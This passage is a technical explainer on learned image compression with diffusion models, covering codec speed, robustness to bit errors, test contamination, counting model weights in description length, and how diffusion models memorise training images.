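Early versions of DiffC were slow mainly because of the search for suitable noise. Vonderfecht and Liu found that an existing program took 140 milliseconds for each 16-bit chunk, so a one-kilobyte file took over a minute to encode. They rewrote the search to run on graphics processors, which cut it to under 3 milliseconds per chunk. Running the diffusion network now takes most of the time.

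The times below were measured on different computers with images of different sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. The A40, RTX 3090 and A100 are Nvidia graphics processors.

| Codec | Hardware | Images | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A40 | Kodak | 0.6–9.4 s | 2.9–8.5 s |
| DiffC, SDXL | A40 | DIV2K | 3.2–46 s | 15–37 s |
| DiffC, Flux | A40 | DIV2K | 21–321 s | 99–215 s |
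| CADC | RTX 3090 | Kodak | 0.034 s | 0.355 s |
| CoD-Lite | A100 | 1,920 × 1,024 | 0.016 s | 0.024 s |
| CoD-Lite | Server processor | 1,920 × 1,024 | 0.287 s | 0.202 s |

DiffC's encoding times vary widely because larger compressed files need more denoising steps. With Flux, the slowest setting takes over five minutes to encode one picture. H-DDCM takes 1.3 seconds to encode and decode a picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 5.5 seconds for DiffC and 61 for the original DDCM. H-DDCM still takes 44 seconds with Flux.

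CoD-Lite is faster partly because it runs its network once, and partly because it uses convolution instead of attention. Attention, which many diffusion models use, lets every part of a picture influence every other part and becomes very slow for large pictures. Convolution combines only neighbouring values. Jia and colleagues examined a larger model of the same family and found that 19 of its 26 layers used almost only nearby parts of the picture. The compressed summary had already settled the overall layout. Replacing attention with convolution cut decoding time from 331 to 24 milliseconds. The FID rose from 37.5 to 41.4, but better training then reduced it to 31.5. The larger version has an FID of 28.0 and takes 66 milliseconds.

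CoD-Lite decodes in real time on an A100 GPU, but classical codecs are faster even on a laptop. CoD-Lite decodes about 82 million pixels per second on the A100 and about 10 million on a server CPU. In a test by Sneyers and colleagues, a laptop decoded about 120 million pixels per second with AVIF and more than 400 million with JPEG. This speed difference is a good reason to use a classical codec for a website that sends one picture to a million phones.

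Diffusion codecs are closer to classical codecs in encoding speed than in decoding speed. CoD-Lite encodes about 7 million pixels per second on the server processor, while AVIF's slowest setting encoded about 0.4 million on the laptop. CADC also encodes much faster than it decodes. Sheng and colleagues argue that this suits a phone sending images to a satellite, because a powerful computer on the ground can do the decoding.

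### Damaged files

These comparisons assume that every bit arrives correctly. A weak radio link or a storage fault can corrupt some bits, and the likely damage depends on how the file is structured.

In a JPEG file, a flipped bit can turn one Huffman codeword into another of a different length, making the decoder misread everything after it. Even if the decoder recovers the codeword boundaries, later blocks can be too bright or too dark, because the file stores each block's average as a change from the previous block's. An encoder can limit this damage by inserting restart markers, where decoding starts afresh. BPG and VVC use arithmetic coding, which is more fragile because one wrong bit usually corrupts everything up to the next point where the decoder resets.

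UQDM and CADC also use arithmetic coding. UQDM has a further weakness because its network calculates the probabilities for each step from the picture received so far. An early error changes that picture and therefore the probabilities, which makes the rest of the file unreadable. Small rounding differences between the sender's and receiver's computers could have the same effect, even without a transmission error. HEVC and VVC avoid such rounding differences by specifying the decoder's arithmetic exactly.

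Each DiffC chunk identifies noise from a list shared by the encoder and decoder. If one chunk is wrong, the decoder adds the wrong noise to some of the values, and the model makes its next prediction from a damaged image. The later corrections then no longer fit, because the encoder calculated them for the undamaged image. Errors near the start should do the most harm, since the first chunks determine the large shapes. H-DDCM stores its choice of patterns at each step as one or a few large numbers, so a single flipped bit can replace many patterns.

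CoD-Lite should cope better with a flipped bit. It encodes a picture as a series of codebook entry numbers, all the same length. In the test at 0.0156 bpp, a 256 by 256 picture had 256 entries of 4 bits each. A flipped bit would change only one entry, and the damage should stay local because the network mostly combines neighbouring values. But the damaged patch might contain sharp, plausible texture, so a viewer could miss the error more easily than a broken JPEG block.

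All this follows from the file formats, not from measured error rates. Any of these files could carry error-correcting codes, which add bits but repair a limited amount of damage. A 370-byte file could carry many of these extra bits and still be smaller than a JPEG of several kilobytes, so a fragile diffusion codec might still be the better choice on a bad connection.

### Are the test images really new to the models?

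A learned codec has an unfair advantage if its training set contained the test images. Before testing DiffC, Theis and colleagues removed 744 images from ImageNet's validation set that were also in the training set, and another 4,952 that were duplicates. They found the overlap by comparing hashes, which are short values calculated from each file. This method catches exact copies but misses crops and resaved versions, because their hashes are different.

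The 744 overlapping images cannot explain a large lead over BPG. The validation set has 50,000 images, so even if the model had used no bits for those 744, the average file size would have fallen by less than 2%.

Kodak is harder to judge. Its 24 photographs have been available since the 1990s, and compression researchers have copied them widely, so Stable Diffusion's huge training set of web images could easily include them. Vonderfecht and Liu do not describe a check for copies. The 2% argument does not apply here because people usually share the Kodak photographs as a set, so a web collection that has one probably has most of the others.

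In Ho and colleagues' model, however, being in the training set saved an image less than 1% of its bits on average. An image that appears many times in the training data could benefit more. Photographs taken after the training data were collected would give a cleaner test, especially if researchers matched them to the Kodak images in subject and size.

A test can also favour a codec even if no test images are copied from its training set. CADC and PICS were trained on the training parts of DIV2K and CLIC 2020, then tested on other pictures from the same sources. In those tests, they could also use regularities specific to each collection, which a classical codec could not. Kodak comes from a different source, so it gives a better idea of how they would perform on unfamiliar photographs.

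Vonderfecht and Liu chose DiffC's sequence of noise levels using the same 24 Kodak photographs they then tested it on. This probably had little effect, since they found that other sequences barely changed the results. The choice of quality measure may matter more. CADC, PICS and CoD-Lite were all trained to reduce LPIPS, and PICS was also trained on a version of DISTS, so good scores on these measures are partly a result of that training. DiffC, BPG and VVC were not optimised for either measure.

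Even papers that use the same test set can evaluate codecs differently. Sheng and colleagues used whole Kodak photographs and left out FID because 24 images are too few. Jia and colleagues cropped the photographs to the central 512 by 512 pixels and calculated FID from many overlapping 64 by 64 patches. Their score of 31.5 is useful for ranking codecs within their own test, but it measures the realism of small patches, so a picture with convincing skin and hair could score well even if it showed the wrong face.

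## When the size of the model is counted

The comparisons between diffusion codecs and classical ones counted only the bits in the compressed files. By that measure, nothing could beat Ana and Ben's numbered list of a million photographs, because the photographs stored in the decoder aren't counted. A diffusion model's weights also take up space in the decoder, from about a hundred megabytes to many gigabytes, and a fair comparison sometimes has to include them.

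### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts everything Ben needs to recover the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total as

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D once Ben has the model. Ana sends the model's weights first and then the compressed images, so this is a two-part code.

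The weights are a fixed cost, while the saving grows with the number of images. Suppose the model takes up S bits, and an image takes b_classical bits with a classical codec and b_model bits with the model. For N images, the model gives the smaller total if

S + N · b_model < N · b_classical

which means that N must exceed the break-even number

N* = S / (b_classical − b_model)

Strictly, S should be the difference in size between the two decoders, but a classical decoder takes a few megabytes at most.

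A regularity takes up room in the weights once and shortens the file of every image that has it, whereas a memorised image takes up room in the weights but shortens only its own file. Memorisation therefore mostly moves bits from the files to the model, which doesn't reduce the total length of the two-part code.

### Fifty thousand small images

Lossless coding gives the clearest comparison, because every codec returns the same images. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, or 153.6 MB uncompressed.

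Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) compared lossless codecs on this collection in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*. FLIF, the classical codec, needed 4.14 bits per dimension, close to the 4.19 that Zhang and colleagues reported. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) trained VDM, the diffusion model they introduced in *Variational Diffusion Models*, for short code lengths instead of attractive samples. It needed 2.72 bits per dimension. Li and colleagues' model, W-PCDM, needed 2.37. It uses a wavelet transform, as JPEG 2000 does, and codes a half-size version of the image before the remaining detail.

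Compared with FLIF, VDM saves 27 MB on the 50,000 images and W-PCDM saves 34 MB. Each model keeps its advantage only if its weights take up less space than it saves. Kingma and colleagues describe a VDM network with 32 blocks in each direction and 128 channels, which implies about 30 million weights. Li and colleagues give sizes of 35 and 42 million weights for CIFAR-10. These could be two versions of W-PCDM or two networks that work together, so it has at least 35 million weights and possibly 77 million.

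| Codec | Compressed images | Weights at 2 bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 79.5 MB | none | 79.5 MB |
| VDM | 52.2 MB | about 60 MB | about 112 MB |
| W-PCDM | 45.5 MB | at least 70 MB | at least 115 MB |

FLIF compresses the collection to a smaller total size than either diffusion model once the weights are included. VDM saves 545 bytes per image over FLIF and W-PCDM saves 680, so each would need more than 100,000 similar images to break even, at least twice as many as this collection contains.

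VDM's rate and the theoretical code length of 2.35 bits per dimension that Li and colleagues report for W-PCDM both come from held-out images. A two-part code would instead store the training images, which might take slightly fewer bits. If the difference were 0.03 bits per dimension, as in Ho and colleagues' model, it would reduce the total here by less than 0.6 MB, far too little to change the result.

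The diffusion rates also depend on bits-back coding, in which the encoder uses bits from already compressed images to make the random choices it needs for the noisy versions of each image. The decoder can work out those choices and recover the bits, which offsets many of the bits needed to send the noisy versions. Li and colleagues point out that the method needs an initial supply of bits and a fixed decoding order. These requirements are acceptable for an archive but make compressing a single image inefficient.

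With a larger collection, a diffusion model can save space even when its weights are counted. For ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Kingma and colleagues doubled the number of channels, which brings the network to roughly 120 million weights, or 240 MB. Its theoretical code length was 3.72 bits per dimension, compared with the 4.52 that Zhang and colleagues reported for FLIF on small ImageNet images. This saves about 307 bytes per image, so the savings equal the size of the weights at about 780,000 images. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the total including the weights would be about 6% smaller than with FLIF. That margin is rough, because the two papers may have shrunk the pictures differently and real files would be slightly larger than the theoretical length.

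### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Weights are commonly stored in two bytes each, but they can take less space. VDM would need to use about 7 bits per weight, instead of 16, to match FLIF on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary file compression shrinks a model's weights only slightly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Language Modeling Is Compression* on a language model with 38 million weights of 16 bits each. Gzip reduced the weights to 92.2% of their original size, and the stronger LZMA2 reduced them to 89.1%, which is still more than 14 bits per weight.

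Rounding the weights more coarsely, or removing some of them, can save much more. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) collects figures for networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The weights took at least 428 million bits in an uncompressed network, but about 14 million in a network compressed by such methods, with similar accuracy.

Rounding the weights could do more harm to a lossless codec than to a classifier, though, because the codec needs accurate probabilities for every pixel value, while the classifier only has to choose one of ten labels. Kingma and colleagues note that code length is sensitive to fine detail and exact pixel values. With 4-bit weights, VDM would take up 15 MB, and its rate could rise from 2.72 to 3.35 bits per dimension before it lost its advantage over FLIF. Measuring the code length again with rounded weights would show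 how much harm rounding does.

Blier and Ollivier cite a classical result that gives a rough idea of how precisely to store each weight. Under strong assumptions, learning d parameters from n items adds about (d/2) log₂ n bits to the total. For 50,000 images this is 7.8 bits per weight, or 29 MB for VDM, slightly more than the 27 MB available. However, they point out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions and may contain much less information than the formula suggests.

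### Larger models need larger collections

Delétang and colleagues measured the effect of model size directly, using language models as lossless compressors. One of their test sets was a gigabyte of small greyscale patches cut from ImageNet photographs. The language models were trained mainly on text, but they could adapt to a patch as they processed its pixel values. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

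| Compressor | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4% | 1,453.4% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0% | 14,048.0% |

Chinchilla compresses much better than PNG when its weights are not counted. The paper's abstract gives its rate as 43.4%, which is better still. With the weights included, the compressed version of the gigabyte of patches takes up 140 gigabytes.

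If these rates held for any amount of similar data, Llama 2 would compress better than PNG above about 275 gigabytes. Chinchilla would compress better than PNG above 1.3 terabytes, but better than Llama 2 only above 2.3 terabytes. The best model size therefore depends on the amount of data. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small models of different sizes on text.

Some of those small models beat a general compressor on the collection they were fitted to, even with their weights counted. One with 3.2 million weights, trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with the weights included. LZMA2 compressed it to 23.0%. But the same model more than doubled the size of the ImageNet patches, which were unlike its training data.

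On a fixed collection, enlarging the model can add far more data than it saves, as happened with VDM. Kingma and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 version with twice as many channels, using flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of the images as extra training data. The theoretical code length fell from 2.65 to 2.49 bits per dimension. This saves 3 MB over the 50,000 images, but the roughly 90 million additional weights take up 180 MB.

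### Break-even for DiffC

Lossy files are much smaller, so there are fewer bytes left to save on each image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Vonderfecht and Liu used it in DiffC, has 943 million weights, or 1.9 GB at 2 bytes each. Suppose DiffC compresses a 512 by 768 photograph to 0.0123 bpp, as in the earlier example of a 600-byte file, and VVC uses 0.0242 bpp. DiffC then halves the file size, but half of a tiny file is only 585 bytes. The break-even number is

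1,886,000,000 / 585 ≈ 3.2 million images

At that point both archives take up 3.8 GB. With DiffC, half of this is the model.

The calculation depends on comparing pictures of equal quality, and at these rates the two codecs' pictures are not equal. VVC's would look blurred, while DiffC's would look sharp but contain invented detail. If VVC needed 0.1 bpp to look as good to viewers, DiffC would save 4,300 bytes per photograph and break even at about 440,000 photographs. If quality were measured by PSNR, VVC might need no more bits than DiffC, in which case DiffC would never break even.

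The next table uses the same saving, 585 bytes per image, for every model to show the effect of model size alone. The actual saving would differ from model to model.

| Model | Weights | Size at 2 bytes each | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoD-Lite, decoder only | 52 million | 0.1 GB | 180,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 943 million | 1.9 GB | 3.2 million |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 8.9 million |
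| Flux | 12 billion | 24 GB | 41 million |

For CoD-Lite, the table leaves out the encoder's 28 million weights, because Ben doesn't need them to open a file. Jia and colleagues designed this codec for speed, but its small decoder also makes it much easier to justify in an archive. They say that typical learned codecs that minimise distortion have under 10 million weights, or 20 MB. Such codecs would break even sooner for the same saving, but they produce blurry pictures at low bit rates.

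Flux takes up almost five times as much space as SDXL for similar compression, so small decoders are a more promising way to reduce the total size than larger and better models.

### When the weights can be left out

Whether to count the weights depends on who has to store or send them, and for what purpose. If Ben already has Stable Diffusion on his computer for making pictures, DiffC needs no additional weights, because it uses the model unchanged. Adding the 1.9 GB of weights to the size of Ana's photographs would then be as odd as adding the size of the web browser's decoder to every JPEG.

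The size of the weights also matters little if they aren't sent over the link with limited capacity. A rescue service could install CADC's decoder on a ground computer long before anyone sends it a picture by satellite, so the satellite link would carry only the compressed picture.

The size of the weights can still matter when there are many users, because each user may need a separate copy. A server that decodes pictures for a million people needs only one copy of the model, but if people decode the pictures on their phones, each phone has to download its own copy and then save that many bytes on pictures to break even. At a saving of 585 bytes per picture, someone who receives 100 pictures a day would need 88 years to make up for downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, or about five years for CoD-Lite's decoder.

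The model's weights have to count toward the total size when the goal is to store one collection in as little space as possible. Suppose a museum trains a model on its own photographs and archives the compressed files. Nobody can open the files without the model, and the model has no other use. The museum also has to keep that exact version, since a retrained decoder might produce nonsense from the old files, as happened with the face files in Katakol and colleagues' experiment.

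In an intermediate case, the museum adapts a model that everyone already has, and needs to compare only the size of the weights it adds with the extra saving from the adaptation. *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation for Learned Image Compression* described added layers with less than 2% as many weights as the codec. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2% would be 38 MB. An extra saving of 585 bytes per image would cover this after about 65,000 images. This calculation separates the general regularities, which the shared model supplies, from those of the museum's collection, which the added layers supply.

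### Sending no weights at all

Ben can also train the same model himself on the images that have already arrived, so it never has to be sent. This is called prequential coding.

Ana and Ben first agree on a network design, a training program and a random seed. Ana sends the first batch of images with an ordinary codec such as FLIF. Both then train the network on that batch and end up with identical weights. Ana uses this model to compress the second batch, and Ben uses it to decode it. They train again on both batches, and continue until Ana has sent the whole collection. If the batches end at images t₁, t₂, …, N, the total is

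L = L_FLIF(images 1 to t₁) + Σ −log₂ p_k(images tₖ + 1 to tₖ₊₁)

where p_k is the model trained on the first tₖ images. Apart from the training program, which is small, nothing else has to be sent.

The method still uses extra bits because the early models compress poorly. The following invented rates show where those bits come from for CIFAR-10 if the final model needs 2.72 bits per dimension.

| Images | Model | Bits per dimension | Size |
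|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | FLIF | 4.14 | 7.9 MB |
| 5,001–10,000 | Trained on 5,000 | 3.40 | 6.5 MB |
| 10,001–20,000 | Trained on 10,000 | 3.10 | 11.9 MB |
| 20,001–50,000 | Trained on 20,000 | 2.85 | 32.8 MB |

In this example, the prequential code takes 59.2 MB in total, 20 MB less than FLIF. The final model would have compressed all 50,000 images to 52.2 MB, so the other 7 MB is the overhead of learning the model during encoding. A two-part code would also have to include the model's weights, which take up about 60 MB at 2 bytes each. That would bring its total to about 112 MB, more than FLIF needs.

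Blier and Ollivier interpret the 7 MB as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a model that learns from few examples counts as simple, however many weights it has. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this quantity regret, and it has the same role there as the size of the model in a two-part code.

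Blier and Ollivier tested prequential coding on image labels. The receiver already had the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the sender had to transmit only each picture's class, one of ten. Without a model, this takes 166,000 bits. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, while a two-part code with compressed weights took more than 14 million. The experiment shows that a network's weight count can greatly overstate how many bits it takes to learn the network. It doesn't show how many bits the method would save on the pictures themselves, which contain far more information than their labels.

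At first, a large network can also do worse than no model. In the same experiment, one network needed about 1,000 labels before it beat random guessing on new ones, and about 5,000 before it had made up for its early losses. Switching between models helps, for example by using a simple one until the large one has enough data.

The main obstacle is computing time, because Ben has to repeat all of Ana's training before he can see the last picture. Kingma and colleagues trained VDM for nine days on eight of Google's TPU chips to reach 2.65 bits per dimension. It fell below 2.80 after two and a half hours, so stopping early would make the method much faster but add about 3 MB of data. Ben would still have to train several models in succession, and his computer would have to match Ana's arithmetic exactly. He also couldn't open one photograph from the middle of the archive without decoding everything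 before it.

With lossy compression, Ben never receives the originals, so he and Ana both have to train on decoded images. If the decoder has added detail that was not in the originals, the next model learns from that detail too.

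## How a diffusion model comes to memorise some training images

Training adjusts a diffusion model to reduce its error only on the images in its collection. The model would reach the lowest possible error by storing the whole collection rather than learning what photographs look like in general. Large models store far less than the whole collection, but they do memorise some images.

### The perfect denoiser for a finite collection

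A perfect denoiser outputs a weighted average of the possible clean images. During training, the only candidates are the N training images y₁, …, y_N. The best estimate is therefore

x̂₀ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖xₜ − aₜyᵢ‖² / 2sₜ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖xₜ − aₜyⱼ‖² / 2sₜ²)

The weights add up to 1. A training image has a large weight if the noisy picture xₜ is close to aₜ times that image.

Suppose the collection consists of two one-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and the noisy value is 0.5.

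| Noise | aₜ | Weight of black | Weight of white | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.28 | 42% | 58% | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Light | 0.95 | 0.006% | 99.994% | 0.9999 |

Under heavy noise, the estimate is a grey between the two images. As the noise falls, the estimate moves to white, although a value of 0.5 with so little noise would normally suggest light grey. Every run of the reverse process ends at exactly black or white, so this model can never generate a grey pixel. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) derive the same result for a collection of any size, showing that the perfect denoiser generates only copies of the training images.

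With full images, one weight dominates much earlier, because the distances add up over all the pixel values. For example, the values of two CIFAR-10 images might typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range. Halfway through Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, a noisy version of the first image looks like static to a person, but the formula typically gives that image more than a hundred trillion times the weight of the second.

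The I-MMSE relation implies that, with a perfect denoiser, DiffC would also need only log₂ N bits, plus overhead, to send each of the N training images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, log₂ N is 15.6. The model would then be equivalent to Ana and Ben's numbered list of photographs. It would give every other image a probability of zero, so it couldn't encode a new photograph.

Lower training error is therefore not always better. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the denoiser for the true distribution of images does not minimise the training error, so a network that reached the minimum would have learned a different denoiser from the one its designers wanted.

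### Why large models stop short

Gu and colleagues tested how closely real models approach this optimum. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A standard model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies among 10,000 samples. The proportion of copies stayed close to zero with 10,000 or 20,000 training images, but was noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. When they trained ten times longer on 1,000 images, more than 90% of the samples were copies.

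A network may memorise less of a large collection because it has too little capacity. Gu and colleagues found that widening the network raised the largest set it could almost fully memorise from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies the same balance between capacity and set size in simplified mathematical models.

But storage space alone can't explain the limit. The widest network had 219 million weights, or 438 MB at two bytes each, while 5,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images take up only 15 MB. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 images with random labels, more than 65% of its samples were copies. Labels divide a collection into smaller groups, and the model can learn each group almost as if it were a small collection. A caption is a very specific label, so text-to-image models may be prone to the same kind of memorisation.

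A diffusion model trained on enough images learns to make good pictures long before it starts copying its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. A network with 4 million weights produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training after the pictures become good but before copies appear therefore gives good pictures without copies.

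Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorise grew in proportion to the size of the training set even when they used every image at every step, so that images in small and large sets appeared equally often. The longer time therefore cannot be explained just by each image appearing less often in a larger set.

They attribute the delay to abrupt changes in the perfect denoiser's output. When there is little noise, a small change in the noisy picture can switch the output from one training image to another. Neural networks learn smooth functions first and such abrupt changes much later. The smooth part of the denoiser is nearly the same for any large sample from the same source, so it contains the regularities of images in general and of the collection. The abrupt part depends on the individual images. A model therefore learns regularities before it memorises images, and stopping training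 early prevents most of the memorisation.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that early stopping and the linear growth of memorisation time with training-set size largely explain why large models rarely copy. In their tests on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, the time to memorise again grew in proportion to the size of the set. Larger networks started memorising sooner but also produced better pictures before that point. They acknowledge that some of their findings may not hold for much larger models and collections. Their explanation also applies to a collection as a whole, though some images may be memorised long before the rest.

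Copying also ends gradually. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four models on different random samples of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. They estimated how much information a generated picture gives about which model produced it. A single picture is enough to identify its model if the models only copy, but it provides no information about its source if they have all learned the same distribution.

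This quantity fell over a more than tenfold range of training set sizes, and larger networks needed larger sets before it fell. When the set was just large enough to stop copying, the generated images were new but blurred. Beyond that size, the part of the quantity that depended on the choice of training images halved each time the set doubled. A model that no longer produces copies can therefore still depend noticeably on which images were in its training set.

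### Measuring memorisation in bits

Counting copies among generated images misses images that the model has partly memorised or rarely generates. Code length can measure memorisation in these images too. Ho and colleagues report code lengths of 3.75 bits per dimension for held-out images and 3.72 for training images, a difference of about 92 bits per image. Because these figures are rounded, the true difference could be from about 60 to 120 bits.

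At 3.75 bits per dimension, an image takes 11,520 bits. A perfect memoriser would need 15.6 bits, so the model's saving of 92 bits per image is about 0.8% of the possible saving. Over the whole training set, the model saves 0.6 MB, while its 35.7 million weights take up 71 MB at two bytes each. Gated PixelCNN, an older model that predicts one pixel at a time, had a gap of 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image.

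Ho and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that their model was not overfitting. That is reasonable for the average image, but the same 0.6 MB could come from fully memorising 400 images and none of the other 49,600. The training method also discouraged memorisation. Ho and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and reported results from the point in training with the best FID. Without dropout, the pictures were worse and showed signs of overfitting.

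In a model trained on a small set, the saving can be much larger. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes a model trained by hiding pixel values instead of adding noise. After training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, it could closely restore a training image with 95% of its values hidden. The remaining 5% takes up about 154 of the image's 3,072 bytes. If Ana and Ben used shared random numbers to choose which values to keep, she could send him only those bytes and he could restore a close copy of the image.

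The average over a whole file also hides where in the denoising process the saving occurs. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, added the same amount of noise to training images and held-out images, and compared how accurately models restored them. The measure is the relative gap

G = (held-out error − training error) / training error

where both errors are mean squared errors. They tested models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply on either side. It grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. With enough training, the error on held-out images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

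Memorisation helps denoising most at intermediate noise levels, where the noisy picture contains enough information to identify a training image but lacks much of its detail. Under very heavy noise, even a perfect memoriser outputs roughly the average of the whole collection, which is no closer to a training image than to a new one. When the noise is very light, a real network's estimate stays close to its noisy input, whether or not the image was in the training set.

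The number of bits DiffC needs for a step is proportional to the squared error, so larger errors mean larger files. If G is 0.1 at some noise level, a held-out image takes 10% more bits at that step than a training image. Memorisation could matter more for lossy compression than Ho and colleagues' average suggests, because that average includes the invisible detail that a lossy file leaves out.

For example, the first 0.12 bits per dimension, or 368 bits per image, gave a picture with a typical error of 12 brightness levels. If half of the 92-bit saving fell within those 368 bits, a lossy file would be about an eighth shorter for a training image than for a held-out one. This is only an illustration, since Kaiser and Kollmann measured errors in other models and did not calculate file sizes. Even so, tests of lossy codecs on training images may be more misleading than one would expect from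 the 0.8% figure.

The noise level also affects whether memorisation leads to copying, because the heavy-noise steps determine a picture's layout. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) argue that a model needs to memorise only at low noise levels to make good pictures. For the heavy-noise steps, they replaced each training image with a single noisy version of it, so the network was never trained on the clean original at those steps. This reduced copying without making the pictures worse, even when the training set had only 300 photographs of faces. A model trained this way can reuse fine detail from its training images while generating new layouts.

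### Duplicated images

Repetition is the clearest cause of memorisation. If an image occurs 100 times in the collection, storing it once in the weights shortens the compressed files of all 100 copies. The training loss leaves out the size of the weights but includes the error on every copy, so reducing the error on a repeated image lowers the total loss more than the same reduction on an image that occurs once.

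López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, tested this by repeating 64 of the CIFAR-10 training images between 2 and 800 times. The repeated copies made up roughly a fifth of the enlarged training set, but a third of the 50,000 generated samples were copies of these 64 images. As a control, they trained a model on the same training set without the duplicates.

They also measured memorisation without using generated samples. They fed a training image to the denoiser, fed the output back in, and repeated this many times at a fixed noise setting. An ordinary image soon drifts towards a different image, while a strongly memorised one stays nearly the same. An image's critical scale is the highest noise setting at which it stays nearly the same.

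| Images | Median critical scale |
|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.137 |
| In the training set once | 0.142 |
| In the training set 8 or more times | 1.04–1.43 |

In the control model, the repeated images had critical scales between 0.12 and 0.27, so repetition caused the increase, not anything special about the images. Most of the increase was present after 8 copies, and going from 8 to 800 raised the critical scale by only 38%. The very small difference between held-out images and those that appeared once is consistent with the small average gap in Ho and colleagues' code lengths.

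### Typical and unusual images

Removing duplicates doesn't make all images equally safe from memorisation. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models memorise typical examples before unusual ones. One might expect the reverse, because regularities don't help a model predict unusual examples. They trained the models on 20,000 different strings of 16 symbols. Each string started as a single symbol, and in each of four rounds they used a set of rules to replace every symbol with two. This gave the strings a layered structure, much as a scene consists of objects and objects consist of parts. Some replacements were more common than others.

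No string appeared twice in the training set, but the models reproduced strings made of common parts earlier than strings made of rare ones. They also reproduced common fragments before any complete string. However, when only the first replacement had common and rare versions, the models did not reproduce the common strings earlier. Common parts therefore seem to matter more than a common overall type.

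The same paper also tested a model trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces at 64 by 64 pixels. It used labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick" to estimate how common each face's combination of features was. By the end of training, 29.2% of the generated pictures were copies of training photographs. On average, the model reproduced faces with common combinations earlier than faces with less common ones. A second test with 1,000 photographs gave the same result. Before it began copying, the model also generated common features too often, so its pictures became less varied.

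The test for copies makes this result more convincing. It uses the same one-third rule as Gu and colleagues, which is harder to satisfy for a typical face because the second-nearest training image is usually close too. The rule should therefore favour unusual faces, yet typical faces were still copied first. However, both training sets were small and contained only faces, and the labels describe just a few features. The result carries over to these photographs, but it could be different for a varied web collection.

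It also concerns only the images that a model generates. López Amado and colleagues added images to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Some of the added images resembled the rest of the set, and others were as unusual as coloured handwritten digits. The 100,000 generated samples included copies only of images that appeared about 8 times or more in the training set, whether typical or unusual. But the critical scale showed memorisation of the digits after a single appearance, and of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures after about 8.

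An unusual image can therefore leave a strong trace in the weights and still almost never appear in the output, because it makes up so little of the training set that the reverse process rarely leads to it. The reverse process reaches typical images more easily because they have many similar neighbours, but this similarity also makes them harder to tell apart.

Unusual images may matter more for compression. A typical face has a short file because the model can predict most of it from regularities, so memorising it saves relatively little. Coloured digits among photographs would take many more bits without memorisation, so memorising them could save more. López Amado and colleagues trained two models, with each added image in only one model's training set. Comparing an image's code length in the two models would show how many bits memorisation saves on it.

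## Recovering training images from a trained model

Measuring a memorised image in bits requires two models, one trained with the image and one without it. Most researchers have used a more direct test called extraction, which recovers training images from a finished model. Extraction resembles decompression, with the prompt as the compressed file and the model as the decoder. If a short caption produces a particular photograph, the details missing from the caption must have come from the weights. How much came from the weights depends on how closely the output matches the photograph and how much of the match the caption or chance could explain.

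### The experiments of 2023

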